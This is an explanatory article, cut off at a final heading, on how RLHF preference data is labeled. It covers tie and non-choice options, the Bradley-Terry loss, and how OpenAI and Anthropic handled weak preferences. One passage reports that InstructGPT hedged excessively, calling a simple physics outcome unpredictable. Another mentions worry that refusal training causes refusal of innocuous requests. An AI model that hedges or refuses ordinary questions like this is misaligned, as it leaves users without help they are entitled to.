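# Labeling Guidelines and Response Formats in Industrial Human Preference Collection

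## What is a preference comparison, and what else can an annotator answer?

A preference comparison is a person's judgment of two responses that a language model gave to the same prompt. An annotator, someone a company pays to judge model output, reads the prompt and both responses and records which response is better. Companies collect many of these judgments and train models on them, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One reason RLHF works, according to Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good answer themselves.

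Sometimes the annotator finds no winner. The responses may be equally good, both wrong, or written in a programming language the annotator cannot read. An answer that names no clear winner is a non-choice. The response format, which is the set of answers the annotator can select, determines whether non-choices are allowed. Under a forced choice, the annotator must name one response as better.

### From a comparison to a trained model

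*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the sequence that most later work has followed. First, people write example answers, and the company trains an existing language model to imitate them. The resulting model then produces several responses to each of many new prompts, and annotators judge which are better. A second model, the reward model, learns from these judgments to give any response a single number. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a language model by replacing the final layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a score. In the last step, the language model answers about 31,000 further prompts and the reward model scores the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

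Annotators don't label anything in that last step, so their judgments reach the language model only through the reward model's scores.

Some newer methods do without a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, show that this method's loss has the same mathematical form as the reward model's. The score of a response now measures how much more probable the response has become since training began. A tie therefore poses the same problem for both methods.

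Four companies have described their annotation work in enough detail to trace it from the annotator's screen to the training loss. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. For its helpful-harmless data, also from 2022, Anthropic had annotators chat with a model and pick one of two responses at each turn, the more helpful one in some conversations and the more harmful one in others. For Llama 2, Meta collected more than a million comparisons in which annotators picked a response and then rated how much better it was. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), part of its public HelpSteer series, NVIDIA asked three to five annotators per task for a preference, its strength and a written reason.

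### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

To learn from comparisons, the reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and closely resembles the rating system for chess players. Write d for the score of the first response minus the score of the second. The chance that an annotator prefers the first is then

s(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

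where s is the logistic function. Equal scores give a chance of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points about 0.95. Only the difference counts. Add ten to both scores and the prediction stays the same.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that leads to this formula. Every response has a fixed true score. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each score and picks the response with the higher total, and the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. Such an annotator always picks a winner, because the two totals are never exactly equal. The formula also allows no third answer, since the probabilities of the two wins add up to one. Some extensions set aside probability for ties, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*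 (2024) adapts two of them to language models.

The training loss measures how badly the prediction fits the annotator's answer. For a general target t between 0 and 1 it is

L = −t log s(d) − (1 − t) log s(−d).

The target t is 1 if the annotator preferred the first response and 0 if they preferred the second. When t is 1, only the first term remains. Values between 0 and 1 are soft labels, and 0.5 is the natural one for a tie.

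The general form dates from the start of the modern method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to teach simulated robots and Atari players from people's judgments of video clips one or two seconds long. A person could prefer one clip, mark the two as equally good, or say that they were unable to compare them. The researchers stored "equally good" answers with the weight split evenly between the clips (t = 0.5) and left "unable to compare" answers out of the database.

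What each answer does to the scores follows from the gradient of the loss, its slope as d changes. The slope of log s(d) is s(−d), and the slope of log s(−d) is −s(d). Since s(−d) equals 1 − s(d), the whole expression collapses to

dL/dd = s(d) − t,

the prediction minus the target. Training moves d in the opposite direction to the sign of the gradient. Suppose the reward model currently puts the first response one point ahead, so that d = 1 and s(d) is about 0.73.

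| Annotator's answer | Target t | Gradient | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response is better | 1 | −0.27 | The gap widens |
| Equally good | 0.5 | +0.23 | The gap narrows |
| Second response is better | 0 | +0.73 | The gap narrows, three times as hard |
| Any answer, if the company drops the pair | none | none | No change |

A tie here pulls the scores together almost as strongly as a win for the first response pushes them apart. Dropping the tie therefore leaves the reward model with a one-point gap between two responses that an annotator judged equal. The effect grows with the model's confidence. At d = 3, another win for the favorite gives a gradient of only −0.05, while a tie gives +0.45. When the scores are equal, a tie doesn't change them. Christiano and colleagues made a similar observation about their Atari experiments with simulated judges, where often neither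 clip earned any points. They wrote that such ties still carried significant information, provided they were not too common.

The same arithmetic applies to forced choice. If an annotator with no preference must pick and tosses a coin, the gradient is −0.27 half the time and +0.73 the other half, which averages to +0.23, exactly the gradient of a tie. Coin tosses add noise, but over many pairs they have the same effect on the reward model as ties. A pair on which two annotators disagree also has this effect, because a split vote produces the same loss as two ties. Breaking ties by habit or by rule, however, can bias the reward model. If everyone without a preference picks the shorter response, the model learns to favor shorter responses. Wang and colleagues included such a tie-breaking rule in the guidelines for HelpSteer2-Preference.

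### Kinds of non-choice

"No clear winner" covers at least five different situations, and the loss above suits only one of them well.

The responses may be equally good. Suppose someone asks for the capital of France, and the responses are "Paris" and "It's Paris." The annotator compares them and finds no difference that matters. A target of 0.5 represents this judgment exactly.

An annotator may also be unable to tell which response is better. For example, two responses give different birth years for a minor painter, and an internet search turns up neither. One of them may well be right, and a better-informed annotator would pick it. A target of 0.5 fairly records this annotator's uncertainty, but it also pulls the two responses' scores together when perhaps they should be far apart.

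Both responses may be unacceptable. In an example from Wang and colleagues' guidelines, a user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One response gives 8 pm and the other 10 pm, but the right answer is 5 am the next day, or 4 am during daylight saving time. No value of t can represent "both are bad", because that judgment describes the level of the two scores and the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between them. Lambert points out that the winning response is often incorrect, and that models can still learn from well-labeled pairs in which every response is wrong. That is true when one answer is less wrong than the other, but it is harder to see what a model should learn from comparing 8 pm with 10 pm.

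Annotators also encounter pairs they cannot compare. For example, a user asks what to write to a friend whose father has died. One response is a few warm lines of sympathy, and the other offers to cook meals and drive people to the funeral. An annotator might think neither is better but refuse to call them equal, because they are good in different ways. This is called incomparability, and it has its own philosophical literature. An annotator who answers this way rejects the assumption behind d that both responses have a place on one scale. Entering 0.5 would record the responses as equal, which the annotator refused to say.

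Finally, the annotator may be unable to judge the task, as when someone who does not write code gets a request to fix a C++ program. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues gave annotators a set of flags, including one that lets those outside the coding group mark tasks that require coding skill. A flagged task gets no rating. This answer tells us whether the task suits the annotator, but nothing about the responses, so leaving it out of training seems clearly right, ideally after sending the task to someone else.

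Dropping every non-choice is therefore sensible in the last case but discards evidence in the first. A company can't know how much evidence it discards unless it asked annotators which case applied. The 2017 format did better than many later ones because it separated "equally good" from "unable to compare." But its second button would still have grouped together annotators who could not tell which clip was better, those who found the clips incomparable and those who did not understand the task.

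### Where a non-choice can vanish

An annotator's lack of preference is lost entirely when the response scale has no option for it. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale, which has "tie" in the middle, with the eight-point scale used in some early work. A scale with an even number of points has no middle, so an annotator without a preference must pick a side, and the recorded answer looks the same as a real weak preference.

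Annotators may record a choice even when they have no preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite survey research that has long found that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that the spread of answers changes a great deal when "I don't know" is an option. They then searched PRISM, a public dataset of ratings, for cases where one person had given the identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44 and judged that in 25 of them the person had no real preference to report. One annotator rated a reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These cases show that people sometimes give ratings without having a real preference, but they are little evidence of how often this happens in comparisons, because the researchers selected them for inconsistency and they are ratings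 of single responses.

Guidelines may discourage annotators from giving an answer that the interface allows. In a robotics experiment in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers used the left and right arrow keys to choose between two animations. The space bar meant "equal," but they were told to try to avoid it. To help with close calls, the screen showed the total reward each robot had earned. Yet the paper also reports that most people in comparisons of this kind preferred the robot with the *lower* total, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy, so the displayed totals often conflicted with their visual judgment.

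Researchers can also filter comparisons by how strong the preference was. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared responses on a five-point scale that included "about the same." When ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, they favored the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. The "slightly better" answers were especially unstable, so the researchers tested models only on pairs with a "much better" answer. This is a reasonable way to get a clean test, but it doesn't show how the models handle pairs that people found close.

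Averaging annotators' answers and rounding the result can also remove a tie or create one. Suppose that zero stands for a tie and one for a slight preference. If three annotators answer 0, 1 and 1, the mean is 0.67, which rounds to 1, so the tie is lost. In HelpSteer2-Preference, no annotator could enter a zero, but answers of −1, −1 and 1 average to −0.33, which rounds to 0. The pair then looks like a tie even though all three annotators chose a winner.

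Any non-choice still in the data must fit the training loss. The general loss accepts t = 0.5 for a tie, but most reward models use the version with only a chosen and a rejected response, which cannot represent one. The company must then drop the pair or choose a winner. Preference strength is often lost too. Lambert notes that answers on the eight-point scale are reduced to a binary signal for training. Meta's margin loss is one attempt to keep some of the information about strength.

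The public release is the last point at which these answers can be removed, and it determines what outsiders can study. Wang and colleagues kept the pairs that averaged to zero in the public HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, although they did not train reward models on them. They removed every sample in which any annotator had voted "neither response is valid." Most companies release no preference data. According to Lambert, as of late 2026, no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. This shortage affects research on ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), which built ties into the Bradley–Terry model, lists the lack of real human-annotated preference data with ties among its limitations.

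## What could InstructGPT's annotators say, and what happened to their ties?

Several OpenAI projects trained models on human comparisons before InstructGPT. In three of them, from 2017, 2020 and 2021, annotators could express indifference, and the researchers did not all handle these answers the same way.

### OpenAI's earlier formats

The 2017 experiments with simulated robots and Atari games, a joint project with DeepMind, gave annotators the most explicit options for not choosing a clip. Christiano and colleagues let annotators answer with the arrow keys. Left and right selected a clip, up recorded a tie, and down meant "can't tell." The instructions were to record a tie when both clips looked about the same, and to answer "can't tell" when the annotator did not understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. The paper describes "can't tell" as marking the clips "incomparable," but the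 instructions were about confusion and did not specifically cover an annotator who understood both clips and thought them good in different ways.

In one task, a robot had to keep a pendulum upright. The instructions told annotators to expect many ties where the pendulum had fallen and many "can't tells" where it was off the side of the screen. Many ties in this task meant that the robot had failed in both clips, and the database stored them just like ties between two good clips. Annotators were supposed to prefer a clip where the pendulum was upright to one where it was out of sight.

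Other instructions reduced the number of ties and "can't tell" answers. For a one-legged hopping robot, annotators were to judge first by movement to the right and, if the two clips were roughly tied on that, choose the robot whose center was higher. In the Atari tasks, they were asked to avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused. This makes sense because the researchers discarded those answers but kept the ties.

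In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to compare summaries of Reddit posts instead of video clips. Before seeing the post, annotators wrote down what they took each summary to mean. They then read the post and rated, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. The scale had a midpoint, and the researchers excluded comparisons in which someone "expresses indifference" when they calculated how often people agreed. Their training loss did not allow for ties, and they do not explain in their description of the reward model whether they dropped these pairs or assigned them a winner.

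They did test how useful weak preferences were. For each annotator, they found the confidence level above which that person's answers could be expected to match the researchers' 80% of the time. Answers below this threshold improved the reward model less than confident ones, but leaving them out made the model worse. This is some evidence for keeping close judgments, although it concerns hesitant choices, not ties.

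The 2021 project, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), was a model that searches the web and answers questions with citations. Annotators compared two answers using five options: "A much better," "A better," "Equally good," "B better" and "B much better." Before training, the researchers merged "much better" with "better" and gave ties a target of 0.5, the soft label whose gradient appeared in the previous section. They also counted each tie as half a win when they evaluated the finished model.

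A WebGPT comparison took about ten minutes. Annotators rated the sources, marked how well those sources supported each claim, and compared the answers on several qualities before giving an overall verdict. They judged only whether a claim was common knowledge or had a reliable reference behind it, so they did not have to find out whether it was true. This rule lets annotators choose between answers in many cases where they can't tell which is right. If two answers give different birth years for a painter and only one cites a good source, the annotator can prefer that one without knowing when the painter was born.

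WebGPT's annotators could also refuse a question at the start by flagging it as senseless or as one that should not be answered. They then skipped the rest of the comparison. Toward the end of the project, the researchers removed these flags, which they felt annotators were overusing, but kept the tie button.

### The InstructGPT screen

InstructGPT replaced pairs with rankings. An annotator first saw each output separately, scored it from 1 (worst) to 7 (best), and answered yes/no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected class, or gave harmful advice. The annotator then ranked all the outputs for the prompt. A published screenshot shows summaries of an article about parrots to be sorted into columns from "Rank 1 (best)" to "Rank 5 (worst)." The caption reads, in part, "Ties are encouraged in cases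 where two outputs seem to be of similar quality."

InstructGPT's format was unusually permissive. Annotators could rank two outputs as equal without justifying it, and their scores recorded whether the tied outputs were both excellent (7) or both useless (1). But the reward model was trained only on the rankings, which didn't include this distinction.

The screen gave annotators no way to leave a single pair unanswered. They could skip a whole task, but once they ranked four outputs, all six pairs had an answer, either a winner or a tie. Rankings also force ties to be consistent, which people's judgments often aren't. Suppose three summaries get slightly worse from first to last. The annotator can't see a difference between the first and second, or between the second and third, but does prefer the first to the third. A ranking can't record all three judgments. If the first two share a rank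 and the last two share a rank, then all three do, and the preference is lost. To keep the preference, the annotator must give different ranks to two summaries that seemed equally good.

Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank outputs to speed up the work. Ranking four outputs gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, while comparing two gives one. The reward model's training set had 33,207 prompts, which would yield between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, counting ties.

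### What the guidelines asked for

OpenAI told its annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues write that the evaluation priorities reflect what they really care about. Using the same priorities in training would have required deciding when a model should refuse a request, and the researchers worried that a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocuous requests.

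Suppose a user asks for a cruel limerick about a coworker, and one output provides it while the other politely declines. An annotator labeling training data should prefer the limerick, since it does what the user asked. In the final evaluation, the same annotator would probably prefer the refusal. In both cases, the choice follows from how the guidelines rank the criteria. Without a ranking, some annotators would find it hard to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness and might want to call it a tie. A clear ranking therefore reduces non-choices, but the answers may reflect the guidelines more than the annotators' own preferences.

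The published excerpt of the evaluation guidelines tells annotators to rate the more truthful and harmless output higher for most tasks. The exception is when the other output is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is not in a high-stakes area such as medicine, law or loan applications. For borderline cases, annotators should ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

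The excerpt has a separate rule for outputs that are about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways. The annotator should consider which is more likely to harm the end user and rank it lower. If this isn't clear from the task, the annotator should mark the outputs as tied. For example, one short history of a town might give the wrong founding date, while another uses a demeaning word for its residents. Which does more damage depends on who reads the text and why, which the annotator doesn't know. The rule makes this a tie, though it is debatable whether that means the two histories are equally bad.

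A separate test of toxic language had different guidelines for resolving conflicts. Annotators ranked continuations of a sentence that might itself be offensive. If all the continuations were plausible, differences in toxicity took priority. A continuation that was slightly more plausible but slightly more toxic had to rank lower, even if the annotator thought the two qualities balanced out.

The project's public repository, OpenAI's *InstructGPT* (2022), links to two sets of labeling instructions, both for evaluations. Training annotators may have had the same rule for conflicting harms or a different one, and they would have needed it less often because helpfulness came first in training. The ties OpenAI later dropped from training were therefore not necessarily like the town-history one.

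Guidelines can affect a model's behavior in ways their writers don't intend. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to reward outputs that admit uncertainty, which they called "epistemic humility," and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedges too much. For example, its answer to a question about what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed was that there was no way to predict the result accurately, and it included the cannonball's size, weight and density among the unpredictable factors.

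### From the ranking to the reward model

OpenAI turned each ranking into pairs and trained the reward model on all the pairs from a prompt together. Earlier, the researchers had tried shuffling the pairs into one large dataset. Each output then appeared in several separate updates, up to eight for a prompt with nine outputs, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Keeping a prompt's pairs together solved this. For a prompt with K outputs, the loss is the average over its pairs of

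−log s(r(winner) − r(loser)),

where r is the reward model's score and s is the logistic function from the previous section. The average divides by K(K − 1)/2, the number of pairs, so that a prompt with nine outputs doesn't count six times as much as one with four.

This formula needs a winner and a loser, and a tie has neither. Ouyang and colleagues state in an appendix passage about batch sizes that "ties were dropped."

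An annotator might rank four outputs with A first, B and C tied in the middle, and D last. The six pairs are A–B, A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D and C–D. OpenAI discards B–C and trains on the other five. In general, a tie among m outputs removes m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so large ties remove many pairs.

| Ranking of four outputs | Pairs used for training |
|---|---|
| A > B > C > D | 6 |
| A > B = C > D | 5 |
| A = B > C = D | 4 |
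| A > B = C = D | 3 |
| A = B = C = D | 0 |

In the last row the annotator has read and scored four outputs, and the reward model learns nothing from the ranking.

Dropping the tie does less damage when B and C are tied in the middle. Both are still ranked below A and above D, so training places their scores between those of A and D. No remaining pair shows that B and C are equal, but their identical results against A and D indirectly pull their scores together. The strength of this effect depends on the scores of A and D.

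Suppose the reward model scores A at 2, B at 1, C at −1 and D at −2. B's loss to A pushes B down with a force of 0.27, and its win over D pushes it up with a force of only 0.05, because B already scores 3 points higher than D. The net force on B is 0.22 downward. By symmetry, C moves up with the same force, so the gap between them shrinks. If OpenAI had kept the tie between B and C with a target of 0.5, it would have added s(2) − 0.5, or 0.38, to both movements. Dropping the tie therefore removes almost two thirds of the force that would have closed the gap.

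If A's score rises to 10 and D's falls to −10, the model is already almost certain about all four pairs that connect B and C to A and D. Together, those pairs pull B and C toward each other with a force of only about 0.0001, while the tie would still have supplied 0.38. Indirect evidence is therefore a fair substitute for a tie when the neighboring outputs are close in quality, but a very poor one when A is excellent and D is gibberish.

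A real reward model can't move four scores independently, since it calculates them all from the text with the same network, so the missing tie matters more. If annotators often prefer longer outputs on other prompts and B is longer than C, the reward model will tend to score B higher. The annotator's tie, which OpenAI removed, is direct evidence that the extra length didn't make B better here.

Ouyang and colleagues do not explain why they dropped ties. They must have known about the alternative, because five of them, including Ouyang, also wrote the WebGPT paper, which kept ties as soft labels. One possible reason is that dropping ties wasted less work for InstructGPT. WebGPT's annotators compared two answers at a time, so dropping a tie would have wasted ten minutes of work, while an InstructGPT ranking with one tie still yields at least five usable pairs. Another possible reason is that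 InstructGPT's annotators were told on screen to tie outputs of "similar" quality, which is a looser standard than "equally good," so some of them probably had a slight preference they didn't record. Even so, a target of 0.5 would have been closer to their opinion than no target. Neither paper compares the two treatments, so it is unclear how much the choice affected the finished models.

By encouraging ties and then dropping them, OpenAI probably ended up with less information about close pairs than a forced choice would have given it. If it had forbidden ties, annotators without a preference would have had to pick an output. That is a less honest answer than a tie, but as the previous section showed, random picks have the same average effect on the reward model as ties do.

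### Who the annotators were, and how often they agreed

OpenAI chose its annotators partly for how well they agreed with its researchers. Candidates ranked several outputs for each prompt and flagged sensitive text, and the researchers compared the results with their own. The soft cutoff was 75% agreement on both the rankings and the flags. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, with a soft cutoff of an average score of 6 out of 7. They were also asked for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. OpenAI made the final selection subjectively.

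The annotators who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a second group agreed 77.3% of the time. OpenAI hired the second group from the same vendors without screening them and used them only to check the results. Ouyang and colleagues call these rates quite high and compare them with the 73% agreement among researchers in the Reddit summary project.

The projects counted ties differently, which complicates the comparison. Suppose two annotators judge 100 pairs. On 80 of them both name a winner, and they agree on 60. On the other 20, one names a winner and the other calls a tie. Stiennon and colleagues would exclude those 20 pairs and report 60 out of 80, or 75%. Nakano and colleagues counted a tie against a choice as half an agreement, which gives 70 out of 100, or 70%. Ouyang and colleagues report the 72.6% without explaining how they counted ties.

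An agreement rate is also little evidence of how many pairs were really close. Leaving recorded ties aside, two very different situations would produce 72.6%. In one, every pair has a better output, and each annotator independently identifies it about 84% of the time. In the other, 45% of pairs are so clear that everyone agrees, and annotators choose at random on the remaining 55%, which are effectively unrecorded ties. Having several people judge each pair would help distinguish these situations, since random choices would produce many split votes. But because of cost, only one annotator judged most of InstructGPT's comparisons.

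The InstructGPT paper doesn't report how many ties the annotators recorded, or what share of comparisons were ties. Its detailed tables on the prompts include the 7.9% of reward model training prompts that annotators marked as ambiguous, but they don't show how many pairs remained after ties were dropped. Outsiders can't count the ties either, because OpenAI's repository has only a model card, sample outputs and the two sets of evaluation instructions. OpenAI did release comparison data for the Reddit summary project and WebGPT. If 2% of InstructGPT's pairs were ties, dropping them hardly mattered, but if 30% were, which is possible when a screen encourages ties, the reward model was trained without a large part of the annotators' judgments.

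*Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) based part of its guidelines on InstructGPT's, but used a slider from 1 to 8 with no option for a tie. Annotators who thought two responses were tied were told to pick 4, a slight preference for the first response, or 5, a slight preference for the second. If the order of the responses is random, this does little harm on average even when annotators always pick 4 out of habit, because the first response is no more likely to be long, polite or correct than the second.

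## Why did the weakest preferences disappear from Anthropic's data?

Anthropic's annotators had no tie button. Anthropic told them to pick one reply even when two seemed equally good, using a button that recorded the weakest possible preference. It then left those comparisons out of its data. This resembles OpenAI's treatment of ties, except that Anthropic's weakest buttons also covered pairs where both replies were bad and pairs where one was slightly better.

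### Two replies at every turn

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) described an early version of the interface, a chat window that showed people two replies, usually with instructions to pick the more helpful and honest one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) used this format to collect training data on a large scale. An annotator wrote a message, read two replies, picked one, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

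In a live chat, a company has a practical reason to make annotators choose, because the conversation can continue from only one reply. A tie button would still have been possible, since the software could have picked a reply at random after a tie.

Annotators had two tasks. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help with anything that could be done in text and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the red-teaming task, they tried to make the model say harmful things and picked the more harmful reply.

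### What "chosen" means in the red-teaming data

When red-teaming, an annotator might ask how to shoplift and get one reply that offers tips and another that refuses. The annotator clicks on the tips, and the chat continues from them. But Anthropic wanted its reward model to give harmful replies low scores, so it reversed the annotator's choice and trained the model to score the refusal higher. The "chosen" reply in the red-teaming data is therefore the one the annotator passed over, while in the helpfulness data it is the one the annotator clicked on.

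Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) explain in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* that showing annotators two replies and asking for the worse one gave them twice as many chances per turn to catch harmful behavior. Asking for the worse reply also matched the annotators' goal, which was to provoke harmful behavior. In early versions of the experiment, Bai and colleagues noticed that having to pick the *least* harmful reply confused some people and often led to errors.

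The drawback was that red-teaming conversations got worse as they went on. After the first turn, the reward model's training data rarely included a good way to handle a harmful request, such as explaining why it is harmful and trying to talk the person out of it. Bai and colleagues call this skill "hostage negotiation." They recommend that others training harmless models have annotators mostly pick the better reply.

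The less harmful reply was often still poor. For *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 "chosen" replies, a random tenth of those in the harmless part of the public dataset. They judged 11.8% acceptable. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were labeled "chosen" because the alternative was worse. The word "chosen" can mislead even careful readers. The paper describes the red-teaming task correctly but later says that annotators preferred to select a failing response over a toxic one, although they had actually clicked on the toxic one.

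### The small A and the small B

Annotators recorded their choice on a row of A and B buttons that also measured preference strength. This is the eight-point scale that Lambert describes, with four strengths for each reply. The buttons for the weakest preferences were a small A and a small B in the middle of the row.

The detailed instructions for the helpfulness task told annotators to press one of these small buttons if the replies were equally helpful or unhelpful, especially if both had serious problems. The stated reason was to "avoid teaching the AI any sort of bad behavior." That reason makes sense only if pressing a small button influences training less than pressing a large one.

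Bai and colleagues kept a comparison only if the annotator had expressed more than the weakest preference. They made no other use of the strength ratings and treated every remaining comparison as binary and of equal weight. The three stronger A buttons therefore all counted as "A is better," the three stronger B buttons all counted as "B is better," and choosing either of the middle two excluded the pair. Bai and colleagues note that their data therefore contains no ties, so they evidently thought ties would fall among the weakest preferences.

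When Anthropic's researchers describe the filter, they don't explain why they used it or why they ignored differences in strength among the comparisons they kept. The instruction suggests that the filter was meant at least partly to remove bad pairs. Meta, by contrast, kept its weakest ratings for Llama 2.

An example from the instructions shows how much one button had to cover. A user who already has a cat has just got a dog, and asks how to introduce them. An annotator could have pressed the small A in any of these cases:

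- Both replies recommend a slow, controlled introduction, and neither is better.
- One reply links to a website that doesn't exist, and the other backs up bad advice with an invented statistic.
- Both replies give sound advice, but the first also mentions that each animal needs its own safe space.

The first pair is a real tie, which Anthropic could have kept as a soft label. Removing the second pair is sensible, because naming a winner might have taught the reward model that invented links are better than invented statistics. The third pair has a winner, so removing it discards a correct preference.

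Anthropic's instructions contain a pair like the third. A user asks the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. One reply explains that the model can't look up prices but estimates a few hundred dollars, while the other says only that the model can't search the internet and so can't help. The instructions call the second reply good but "not quite as helpful" as the first. An annotator who agreed might well have pressed a small button, and Anthropic would then have discarded a judgment that matched its own instructions.

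Anthropic also lost more information by dropping a pair than OpenAI did by dropping a tie. Tied outputs in an InstructGPT ranking usually still had comparisons with other outputs, but Anthropic's annotators saw only two replies at each turn. If that pair was dropped, the reward model learned nothing about how good either reply was, although the one the annotator picked could still appear as context for later turns.

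Annotators placed some bad pairs away from the middle of the scale. Bai and colleagues did not expect annotators to do much fact-checking, and they report that annotators often preferred replies with links that didn't work. In red teaming, two harmful replies meant the attack had succeeded, and the audit's 43.7% figure shows that many such pairs stayed in the data because annotators had expressed more than the weakest preference about which reply was worse.

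### How much did the filter remove?

Anthropic collected the data in three tranches as its models improved.

| Tranche | Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A language model trained to imitate its own behavior when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model, with a reward model selecting the best of usually 16 replies | 52,000 | 2,000 |
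| Online | Models already trained with RLHF, updated about once a week | 22,000 | none |

The tranches add up to 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons. Bai and colleagues define their datasets as excluding the weakest preferences, so these totals include only the comparisons left after filtering. Their descriptions of the filter and the tranches don't give the number of comparisons removed.

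The share of comparisons filtered out probably grew over time. The final reward model predicted annotators' choices correctly 74% of the time on the base data, 70% on the rejection-sampling data and 67% on the online data. Bai and colleagues infer from this that better replies are harder to tell apart. If annotators also had more trouble telling them apart, they would have marked weak preferences more often. The filter would then have removed the largest share of comparisons from the later tranches, which the researchers hoped would teach the reward model subtler distinctions between good replies.

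The filter could also hide overconfidence in the paper's reward model. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness data was very well calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities closely matched how often annotators preferred each reply. They argue that its scores can therefore be trusted to predict what people will prefer, at least on similar data. But they tested the model on comparisons from the same filtered dataset. Suppose the model scores one reply a point higher in each of 100 pairs, which means it predicts a 73% chance that annotators will prefer that reply. If 80 pairs survive the filter, and annotators prefer the higher-scoring reply in 73% of them, the model looks perfectly calibrated. If annotators would split evenly on the other 20, they would prefer the higher-scoring reply in only about 68% of all 100 pairs. The model would then be overconfident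 about the full set of pairs that people see, and the test couldn't detect this.

### Why Anthropic let annotators decide

Bai and colleagues say they mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" themselves because their goal was to test training methods, not to define these words. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful for the effort as a smaller, more thoroughly checked dataset. The helpfulness instructions did limit this freedom by warning at length against invented facts, irrelevant chatter and replies in which the model claims to have a family.

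The crowd was also fairly small, and about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. Only the person having the conversation judged each pair of responses, so the researchers had no second vote to check whether a preference was widely shared.

Anthropic chose which annotators to keep mainly by spot-checking how varied and sophisticated their conversations were. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting discussions with the model would also be better judges of its replies. They also tried having annotators review one another's comparisons, but found that agreement was a poor guide to the quality of a conversation. Choosing between replies was harder in more sophisticated conversations, so people who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. Frequent changes to the models made the scores even harder to interpret.

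This is a good argument against dismissing annotators for disagreeing with others, but it also counts against the filter. If difficult conversations produce more close calls, removing close calls removes a larger share of difficult conversations than of easy ones, even when the annotators who had them stay on the project.

Bai and colleagues compared their own judgments with annotators' on about 320 test comparisons and agreed with them only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They call this poor compared with OpenAI's results, but suspect that the sample was unusually hard, because the reward model's accuracy was also several points lower on it than on the full test set. However, the test set contained no weakest preferences, so the annotators had expressed at least a moderate preference on every pair. Including the closest pairs would probably have lowered the agreement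 further.

Annotators may also have used the buttons differently. One person might press the small A for any modest preference, while another saves it for nearly identical replies. Anthropic's filter would then remove many useful comparisons from the first person and keep toss-ups from the second. *ResponseRank* (2025) tests a way around this problem on MultiPref, a later dataset in which annotators marked each preference as "clear" or "slight." When its method uses these ratings, it compares the strength of two preferences only if they came from the same annotator.

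Some evidence suggests that many close pairs survived the filter. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's public data and averaged the score difference for each pair. The average favored the rejected reply for about 25% of the pairs and was close to zero for many others. In one pair, a user wanted help planning an outdoor running routine. The chosen reply asked what kind of running interested them, and the rejected one asked what kind of program they wanted. The average difference was 0.0027, although the filter would have removed the pair if the annotator had expressed only the weakest preference. In a separate set of pairs with differences near zero, GPT-4 agreed with the human label 54.4% of the time, hardly better than chance.

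The models' estimates don't prove that the annotators had no real preference, because a person may care about something that all ten models missed. But the estimates do suggest that removing the weakest ratings is an unreliable way to remove close pairs.

### What the public data can show

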